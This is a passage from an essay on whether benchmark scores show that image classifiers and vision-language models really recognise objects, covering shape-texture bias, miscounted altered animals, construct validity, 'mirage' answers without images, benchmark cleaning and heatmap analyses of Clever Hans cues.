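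Larger models choose shape over texture more often, even on the test that Burgert and colleagues criticise. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that a very large network chose shape 87% of the time. For vision-language models, the result depends partly on how the instructions are worded. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) moved the share of shape answers between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording. The 22% reported in 2019 therefore reflects one network and its training, and can't be generalised to image models today.

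### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models may also use a new cue, which is information learned from text about what is usually true. A model trained on millions of pages about dogs can answer how many legs a dog has without using the image.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by having an image generator add one leg to pictures of common animals. They discarded the unclear results, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and asked models how many legs each animal had. The five models in the main test were among the best of early 2025, and they made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals they were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs.

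People who saw each altered picture for two seconds counted correctly 94% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, people were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number about a third of the time, so a person who only glances at a picture makes the same kind of mistake.

LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, has an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers into an answer. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's numbers, and it told five-legged animals from four-legged ones with 95% accuracy. The complete model scored 50% on the same pictures because it almost always answered "four". The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which had seen thousands of labelled examples of this exact task when the model had not. But it does show that the encoder's numbers contained the information about the extra leg, and that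 the model's answer did not depend on it.

Some models also did better with help. GPT-4.1's score rose from 10% to 61% after it saw labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The same help raised o4-mini's score only from 0.2% to 8%. Moondream, a very small model that counts objects by pointing to each one, scored 74% without a hint. GPT-4.1's improvement supports Firestone's advice to look for an obstacle before denying that a model has an ability, though following that advice has so far done little for o4-mini.

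A model that answers "four" for a five-legged puma has very probably recognised a puma, or at least a mammal, and based its answer on that. The test is evidence that such models often don't count legs. They use the kind of animal as a cue to the number of legs, much as a model might use grass as a cue to cows. Either cue gives the right answer on nearly every ordinary photograph, but fails when someone presents an image in which the cue and the right answer no longer go together.

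Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, found some support for this reading. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and an altered one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, so the models were not just reacting to the word. But when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to identify, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. The gain is small, perhaps because the parts left visible can still identify the animal, as a feathered leg identifies a bird.

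Their 16 models were newer than those of Vo and colleagues and did better, though still far worse than people:

| | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, animals: five models of 2025 | 100% | 2% |
| Vo and colleagues, animals: people, two seconds | 100% | 94% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues: 16 newer models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
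| Alzahrani and colleagues: people | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Differences between the tests may explain part of the rise from 2% to 49.5%. Vo and colleagues always added a single leg, whereas a giraffe in the newer set may have five heads, which is harder to miss. The newer test also offered four answers to choose from, although the models still got 46.8% without them. The 97.5% for people is the majority verdict of 25 viewers per picture, which is more reliable than a single viewer's answer.

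In about three quarters of their errors, the models gave the usual number, so most errors were not simple miscounts. The models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when a picture had a part removed, but only roughly a quarter to a third of the time when it had parts added.

Step-by-step reasoning was switched off for the main test. Accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on average when it was switched on for four of the models, and by 4.3 when all 16 were warned that some pictures were altered. The two commercial models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not the strongest of 2026, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

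The size of the problem also varies with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 15.1% of the counting questions correctly on altered pictures, and 84.5% of its answers matched the usual expectation. It scored 85.1% on altered industrial pictures and 31.5% on altered medical ones. Depending on which figure is quoted, GPT-5 can appear to rely heavily on what is in the picture or hardly at all.

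Image models also do poorly on tests of basic vision where no familiar fact suggests an answer, so expectation is not the only problem. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported on BabyVision, a test given to both models and children. Three-year-olds scored about 40% and six-year-olds about 65%. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%, although both could name far more objects than any three-year-old. Newer models do better on tests of this sort. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 by 8 to 15 points in each of three groups of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still.

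These models therefore resemble the mixed rule in an unexpected way. They can often name a thing correctly but, when asked about its details, report what such things are usually like. This hardly counts against their recognising a puma if reliable discrimination is enough for recognition. It matters more if the system must represent this particular animal, with the legs it actually has, though the result for LLaVA-OneVision suggests that at least part of the system did represent them.

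### Does predicting people mean seeing as people do?

Some vision scientists go further than comparing networks' scores with people's. They claim that neural networks are the best available models of human sight, because they predict people's errors and the activity of cells in the visual parts of the brain better than any other models do. If that were right, it would be a reason to say networks recognise objects the way we do.

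Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, deny that it follows. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence consists mostly of predictions about how people or brains respond to collections of photographs.
2. In such collections, many cues occur together.
3. So a network can predict a response to one cue by tracking another, and good predictions do not show that the two systems work in the same way.

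The cows and camels example shows how large this effect can be. The shape rule can stand for a person, and the grass rule for a network meant to model that person. On the original benchmark of 1,000 pictures, the grass rule predicts the shape rule's answer 90.5% of the time, though the two rules share no cue. On the swapped set, it predicts only 5% of the answers.

Bowers and colleagues say scientists should instead run experiments that change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis about what matters. The experiment with patches of colour, which people overlooked and networks used, is an example. Bowers and colleagues argue that networks explain almost none of the findings psychologists have collected this way.

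The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with a large set of replies. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) answer in their title that deep neural networks are "not a single hypothesis but a language" for stating hypotheses. On this view, a failure counts against a particular network with a particular training, not against every possible network. The texture result supports this, since a change of training moved the same design from 22% to 81%. But by the same reasoning, a success counts only in favour of the network that achieved it, so each network needs its own evidence.

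Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, object to the alternative of building models to explain one laboratory finding at a time. Such models often can't recognise anything in a photograph, and a model of object recognition should at least be able to recognise objects. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't support the inference that Bowers and colleagues attack. A model of how people recognise objects must be able to do the task, but that ability doesn't show that it works the way people do, because the grass rule can also do the task on the benchmark.

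DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, propose adding the psychologists' experiments to the shared tests that rank networks by their match to brains and behaviour. They thereby concede much of the criticism, because a ranking that included the swapped set would put the grass rule at the bottom. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks*, concede more, reporting that as networks have become more accurate, their strategies have in some respects moved further from those of humans. They blame the training data and methods.

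Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*, take a position between the two sides. They distinguish networks used as tools, which only have to predict well, from networks used as models, which should also help explain what they predict. A model can be good in one respect and poor in another, so researchers should say which one they care about. They judge networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people rapidly name objects.

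One of their reasons is a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) had proposed in *Beyond accuracy*. Two systems that are each right 95% of the time will often be right together by chance, so the measure asks how far their agreement exceeds that. If *o* is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance, the *error consistency* is

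κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

For the grass rule and the shape rule, *o* is 0.905, as before. But *e* is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, which is also 0.905, so κ is 0. Two unrelated systems with those scores would be expected to agree just as often. Geirhos and colleagues compared convolutional networks with people in 2020 and found that consistency between the two was only a little above chance, while the networks agreed closely with one another. In 2021 they reported that networks trained on much larger collections made errors more like people's, though a clear gap remained.

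A high κ would not prove a shared method either. A person and a network might both misidentify a blurred photograph for different reasons, and enough blurred photographs would make them err on the same images. So Bowers and colleagues are right that prediction alone can't show that networks see as we do. Networks may still recognise objects in some other way, and Millière and Rathkopf would say that competence requires no more than that.

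## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Developers and journalists rarely ask whether a model works the way people do before they credit it with an ability. They usually go by its score:

1. The benchmark measures ability A.
2. The model scores highly on the benchmark.
3. So the model has ability A.

The grass rule scores highly on the cow and camel benchmark. Anyone who denies that it recognises cows must therefore deny that the benchmark measures recognition.

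In 2024 the journal *Nature* reported that AI "now beats humans at basic tasks", based on scores on benchmarks with names like "image classification" and "reading comprehension". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability itself. The name indicates only what the benchmark's makers hoped to test. One of Mitchell's examples is a system that classified skin cancers from photographs partly by whether the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

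### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence and personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. They call such a quantity a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about that ability.

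The cow benchmark has *face validity*, because it looks like a test of recognising cows. Its *content validity* is poor, because a test should cover all the important aspects of an ability and only 50 of its 1,000 photographs show an animal in an unusual setting. Its *predictive validity* depends on where someone uses the classifier, since it would predict success on a farm quite well but success on a coastal road badly.

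Two further checks go back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Tests of the same ability should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should not agree too closely with tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). The cow benchmark fails the first check because it ranks the mixed rule first and ties the other two, whereas the shuffled set puts the shape rule 15 points ahead of the mixed rule and 45 ahead of the grass rule. It fails the second because a test of telling grass from sand on the same photographs would have corresponding right answers in 950 of the 1,000 pictures, so a program could hardly do well on one test and badly on the other.

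*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two checks to language models, on the reasoning that benchmarks of mathematical ability should converge somewhat if they all measure it. But benchmarks can also agree because they share a flaw. If every benchmark maker photographed cows in fields, a model that used grass to identify cows would score well on all of their tests.

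Many benchmark papers offer no evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, some of them with pictures, from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of this kind, known as construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. These figures are rough, because most papers were read by only one reviewer and agreement was only moderate on the sample that two people read. A benchmark may still be valid without such evidence, but nearly half of the papers give no support for the inference from a score to the ability it is meant to measure.

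### An exam that works for people

A test can be valid for people but invalid for machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A student who solves the problems could presumably solve them with larger numbers too, given more time. Language models have tended to struggle with large numbers, so their AIME scores would not predict how well they solve the same problems with larger numbers.

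*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general argument. An exam includes only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write incorrect haikus, so a teacher needs only a few questions to find the mistake.

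Formally, let *X* be all the statements and examples that bear on a concept. An interpretation *f* marks each of them as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* set *S* is a smallest set of items that no person gets entirely right without having the correct interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding* if

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

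The term "potemkin" comes from the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam made of keystones is a valid test for a model if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can.

The cow benchmark fits this scheme well. No sighted person sorts animals by the ground they stand on, so a person who labelled 95% of the photographs correctly could almost certainly tell a cow from a camel. The benchmark's makers never had to consider that a person might go wrong by following the grass rule.

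To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the time on production, 40% on editing and about 28% on classification. The paper reports the classification failure rate as 0.55 because it scales the rate so that 1 means guessing, and a guess is right half the time.

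In a second, automated procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, or about 31% of the grades. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own wrong answers.

Whether people would do much better is less clear. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not report human scores on their tasks. Some of the classification items were internet forum posts that experts had labelled for psychological biases. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably mislabel a few of these posts. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee that a person can apply the concept either. The formal definition of potemkin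 understanding is also strict, because a single wrong answer makes someone's interpretation of a concept (*f*) differ from the correct one (*f*\*). A native English speaker who once said "I swimmed yesterday" would therefore count as having potemkin understanding of the past tense.

The combinations of answers are better evidence. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme. That is hard to explain as a slip or an ordinary misunderstanding. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the logical point does not depend on them. Before we treat an exam score as evidence of understanding, we need some reason to think the test-taker could not have passed without it.

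### Answering questions about missing pictures

The grass rule at least needs a picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that vision-language models could often do without one.

Asadi and colleagues first sent models 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories, without attaching any pictures. Versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asked what number a licence plate showed, Gemini 3 Pro gave a full Texas registration. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most of the models then produced them at least 90% of the time.

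The next experiment concerned scores. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or video frames. Three of the benchmarks are general: MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The other three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on medicine. The instructions were the same in both conditions. They define a model's *mirage score* on a benchmark as

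accuracy without pictures ÷ accuracy with pictures

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. On individual benchmarks they kept 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

A model that describes a tumour in an X-ray nobody attached has a fault, and a dangerous one if a patient's upload fails unnoticed. Choosing the right option without the picture is a separate finding, and mostly reflects how the test is written. The instructions required the models to answer from the image and, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, to pick exactly one option. A well-read person given the same instructions and no image would use whatever clues the wording contained, and would also beat chance.

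Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if there were an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing, though they describe this explanation as inferential. It is possible, but they tested only one model, and the new instruction also told it to write out its reasons, which alone might have changed its answers.

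Whatever the explanation, the result matters to people who build benchmarks, because they often screen questions by having a model guess without the picture. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) carefully screened *MicroVQA* this way. When they first had a language model turn biologists' questions into multiple choice, three leading models got between 82% and 88% right without the images. Wrong options were often implausible, and the correct one was about twice as long as the others. So they had one model answer each question without the image and explain how it did so, and another rewrite the question to block that strategy. They repeated this until two different models failed, though some questions never passed and went into the benchmark in an earlier form. They told the answering model that it would not receive the image, which is close to the guessing condition in which GPT-5.1 did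 worse, so some clues probably survived the screening.

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues started with a small language model that cannot take in pictures and has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large benchmark of chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

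This model can't recognise anything in an X-ray, so its high score on ReXVQA shows that a model can do well on the test without being able to read X-rays. It is a real case of the grass rule, relying on patterns in the questions instead of grass. But it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, and the radiologists presumably had not. Its success shows that these patterns can be learned from such training, but not that the radiologists or the multimodal models used them.

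### Correcting one figure for chance

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a mirage score of 0.71, which suggests that nearly three quarters of its performance did not depend on the images.

But a model that knew nothing would get some multiple-choice questions right by luck, in both conditions. To correct for this, we can subtract the chance score from both figures before dividing:

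(accuracy without − chance) ÷ (accuracy with − chance)

If every question had five options, chance would be 20% and the ratio would be 23.8 ÷ 41.5, or 0.57. But some questions have fewer, and Burgess and colleagues put random guessing at 22.0%, which lowers the ratio to 0.55. The same calculation is possible for three models on two of the benchmarks. Every MedXpertQA-MM question has five options.

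| | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

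The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, because the questions Asadi and colleagues used have yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 75% with the X-rays and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 0.67, even if the questions contained no clues to the answers.

The table also conflicts with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. These figures come from the part of the study about cleaning benchmarks, so they may belong to a separate run, but they make the effect look considerably weaker for the strongest of the three models.

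Even a corrected ratio of 0.55 does not mean that GPT-5.1 ignores the image 55% of the time when it has one. Many questions can be answered either by looking or by reasoning from the text, and we can't infer from a model's success without the image which method it uses when it has the image. A birdwatcher who hears that someone photographed a large white bird on a castle moat can guess that it was a swan, but may still look at the photograph if it is available.

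### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that require the picture:

1. Run every model in the comparison without pictures, and note which questions each gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one of them got right.
3. Run all of the models on the remaining questions, with the pictures.

They applied it to three benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the full benchmark and then on the cleaned one.

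| | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The method works very well on the cows and camels if we black out the animals instead of removing the whole picture. The grass rule still gets 950 pictures right, and so does the mixed rule if it falls back on the background. The shape rule has to guess, so it gets about half of the other 50 right. Removing every picture that any rule got right leaves about 25, all of animals in the wrong setting. With the animals restored, the grass rule scores 0% on these, the mixed rule 60% and the shape rule 95%. Cleaning has turned the original benchmark into a small version of the swapped set, and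 the more a rule depends on the background, the more its score falls.

It works there because a cow on grass is no easier to make out than a cow on sand. But a microscopy question that a model can answer from general biology is probably also one of the easier ones to answer with the image, so cleaning leaves the hardest questions. It also tends to leave the faulty ones, because good models would usually be marked wrong on them in both conditions. If 50 of the 1,042 questions had the wrong answer marked as correct and all 50 survived, they would make up about a fifth of the remaining 240.

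B-Clean removes many questions because a model guessed the answer by luck. Suppose a perfect benchmark has five options per question and no clues in the text, and three models guess independently without the picture. A question survives only if all three guess wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark that had nothing wrong with it. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, which is well above half, but this doesn't show that 77% of the questions can be answered without images.

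GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, about 37 correct answers out of 240, where random guessing would give 48 to 53. The score is likely below chance because cleaning removed every question where the text had led GPT-5.1 to the right option. On the remaining questions, any answer the text suggests to it is probably wrong, and a model that repeated its earlier text-only answers would score zero. Failure to use the images can't by itself explain the result, since random guessing would do better. The low score is therefore some evidence that the text still influenced GPT-5.1 when it had the image, although luck may account for part of the shortfall. But the full 46-point drop also reflects the loss of easy questions and the concentration of faulty ones, so it doesn't measure the share of the score that was never visual.

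The results for MMMU-Pro support nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the cleaned questions right, or about 287 of 428, after getting every one of them wrong without the picture. Even with only four options per question, guessing would have produced about 107 correct answers, so the pictures must have helped the model answer many of them. This is better evidence that the model uses images than its 76.0% on the full benchmark.

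Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. They also warn that scores on a cleaned benchmark are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Any other model would have an unfair advantage, because the questions it could answer by luck or from the text alone would not have been removed.

### Newer models

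Later papers have mostly extended the finding. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten subjects. They cut the rate to 7.5% by having a separate network check whether the picture fitted the question before releasing an answer. Studies of this kind usually rely on another model to decide what counts as a mirage, which may make the reported rates somewhat too high. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two such automatic judges with human labels and found that both overestimated the overall rate.

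Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, give the most useful figures on current models. They wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, removed or revised those that could be answered from the text alone, and tested 28 models with and without the images.

| | With images | Without | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
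| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| Average of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% | 9.2% |

All 28 models did worse without images, by 14.5 points on average, though small differences in how some models received the questions may have affected that average. The two best models gained far more from the images than the weakest one, which gained almost nothing. So their lead seems to come largely from using the images, and a single score with images would not have shown that.

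Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score almost the same with images, but GPT-6 Astra scores 11.5 points lower without them. At least part of that gap arises because GPT-6 Astra declined 536 questions, which Han and colleagues counted as wrong, so the gap does not show that it knows less about what the answers are likely to be. It was right on about 222 of the other 580, or 38%, compared with about 32% for Gemini 4 Argon on the questions that it did not decline. GPT-6 Astra may have declined the questions where the text helped least, which would raise its accuracy on the rest. Asadi and colleagues think a model should ask for the missing picture, so the scoring penalised GPT-6 Astra for behaviour they recommend.

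### What to add to a score

The easiest check to add to a benchmark score is to test the model again without the pictures, but this adds the least support to a claim of recognition. If the score barely falls, it was poor evidence that the model saw anything. If it falls to chance, we know only that something in the pictures mattered. A rule that relies on grass instead of the object would pass this test easily, because it also needs the pictures.

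The table compares this with more informative additions. In the last row, each pair is a cow and a camel pasted onto the same background, and a rule gets credit only if it labels both correctly.

| | Grass rule | Mixed rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Whole picture removed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the animal removed | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Backgrounds shuffled | 50% | 80% | 95% |
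| Both pictures in a pair correct | 0% | 60% | 90% |

Removing only the animal is much better than removing everything, since it shows that the background was enough for the grass rule and the mixed rule. But it can't show whether a rule also uses the animal when there is one, so it doesn't separate those two. Changing the conditions does separate them, since the shuffled set gives three clearly different scores. If a model scored 95% on that set, it would be reasonable to say that its success did not depend on grass or sand. A model that relied on a photographer's watermark would need a different test.

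The matched pairs are the strongest test, because the two pictures in a pair differ only in the animal. A rule that ignores the animal must give the same answer to both, so it never gets a pair right, whatever other cues it uses. The shape rule gets about 90% of pairs right if its errors on the two pictures are independent (0.95 × 0.95). The same design would work for vision-language models, with one question and two pictures that call for different answers. A model that answered from the text alone would fail every pair unless its answers varied by chance. Testers would not need to discard easy questions, and they would need to correct only slightly for luck, because two random guesses among five options are both right only 4% of the time.

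Matched controls also help with questions that have no second correct picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses three kinds: a blank image, a wrong image from the same subject, and an image from an unrelated subject. A model that declines to diagnose a blank image has detected that the X-ray is missing. If it also declines when the question is about a knee and the X-ray shows a chest, it must be using at least some of the image's content. Mirages are harder to catch when a picture is present because, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, the output alone isn't enough to identify them.

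A high score on matched pairs would justify saying that a model uses something about the animals to tell cows from camels, at least on the backgrounds tested. Whether the model recognises cows still depends on which other animals it has to tell them from. A program that only checked for a hump could get every pair right but would label a zebu, a humped breed of cattle, as a camel.

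## Whether looking inside a model can settle the question

Behavioural tests can show that a model uses something about the animal, but to find out whether it uses the hump, the outline or an ear tag, someone has to think of each possibility and test it. Pfungst had to work that way because he couldn't look inside Hans. Engineers can read every number in a classifier and trace how it turns a picture into a label, so they might hope to find the cue without guessing.

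### The tag in the corner

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of light and dark in each region of a picture and combines them into a weighted score. On horses, the network scored 81.60 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45, where 100 means ranking every picture with a horse above every picture without one.

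To find out what each classifier was using, the researchers traced its scores back to the pixels by *layer-wise relevance propagation*:

1. Run a picture through the program and note its score for "horse".
2. Divide that score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed.
3. Divide each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and continue down to the pixels.

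If *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *R*ⱼ is the share that unit *j* received, then unit *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) *R*ⱼ

For example, if a score of 10 came from one unit that contributed 6 and another that contributed 4, they receive 6 and 4. If two pixels contributed equally to the first unit, they get 3 each. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixels' shares add up to the score:

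Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

This is the *conservation rule*. A picture that shows each pixel's share as a colour is called a *heatmap*.

The rule ensures that the pixels' shares in a heatmap add up to the whole score, but not that each pixel gets the right share. Giving every pixel the same share would also satisfy it. There are several ways to divide the score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones for the two classifiers.

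The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, all from the same online collection. The benchmark had been widely used for years without anyone noticing the tag.

When the researchers edited out the tag, the older classifier no longer found a horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the older classifier found a horse. Like Pfungst's deliberate head movements, these edits changed only the suspected cue, which makes them better evidence than the heatmaps. The heatmaps were useful for choosing what to edit, but anyone with image-editing software could have made the same edits without looking inside the classifier.

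Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the classifier "does not truly understand the concept of a horse". But four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag alone can't explain a score of 80. The classifier also relied on hurdles at riding competitions and, apparently, on horses and their riders. This makes it more like the mixed rule than the grass rule.

To identify boats, the model relied on water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". In some pictures taken at sea, the boats themselves counted as evidence against "boat" because they hid the water. This is stranger than the grass rule, where the cow doesn't count as evidence against "cow".

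### Searching for cues nobody suspected

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people may overlook what they don't expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which shrinks the heatmaps for a category to a common size, links each one to those most like it, and looks for groups with few links between them. In the older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures, it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures.

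The method also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a cue. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps themselves. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

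In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) extended the search to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using the VGG-16 network. They ranked the categories by how clearly the heatmaps fell into groups, then examined suspicious ones. Many pictures of garbage trucks had the same watermark. Various pictures in the "jigsaw puzzle" category had the same few jigsaw patterns digitally laid over them. Some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) had rounded corners or a wooden mannequin head, and some pictures of mountain bikes had a grey border.

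They tested several of these cues by adding them to pictures from other categories and removing them from the original pictures. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the probability the network assigned to the cue's category.

| Suspected cue | Added to other pictures | Removed from its own |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: pattern 3 | +95.4 | −93.1 |
| Jigsaw puzzle: pattern 2 | +84.2 | −91.6 |
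| Jigsaw puzzle: pattern 1 | +1.6 | −1.5 |
| Stole: mannequin head | +0.8 | −37.1 |
| Stole: rounded corners | +0.04 | −17.6 |
| Mountain bike: grey border | +0.01 | +2.1 |

The grey border shows how a heatmap can mislead. It stood out in the heatmaps as the other cues did, but adding it to 2,000 pictures made almost no difference, and removing it from 17 made "mountain bike" slightly more probable. Anders and colleagues suggest this is because other categories, such as espresso makers, have borders too. They also show a picture of a moped that the model classified as a "mountain bike" when they added the border, so a single striking edit can mislead too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns against inferring a model's general behaviour from a heatmap of one input.

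Adding the mannequin head and rounded corners had little effect, but removing them had a considerable one. They apparently supported the answer "stole" when other signs of a stole were present, but weren't enough to produce it alone. The removal results come from only 13 and 10 pictures, however.

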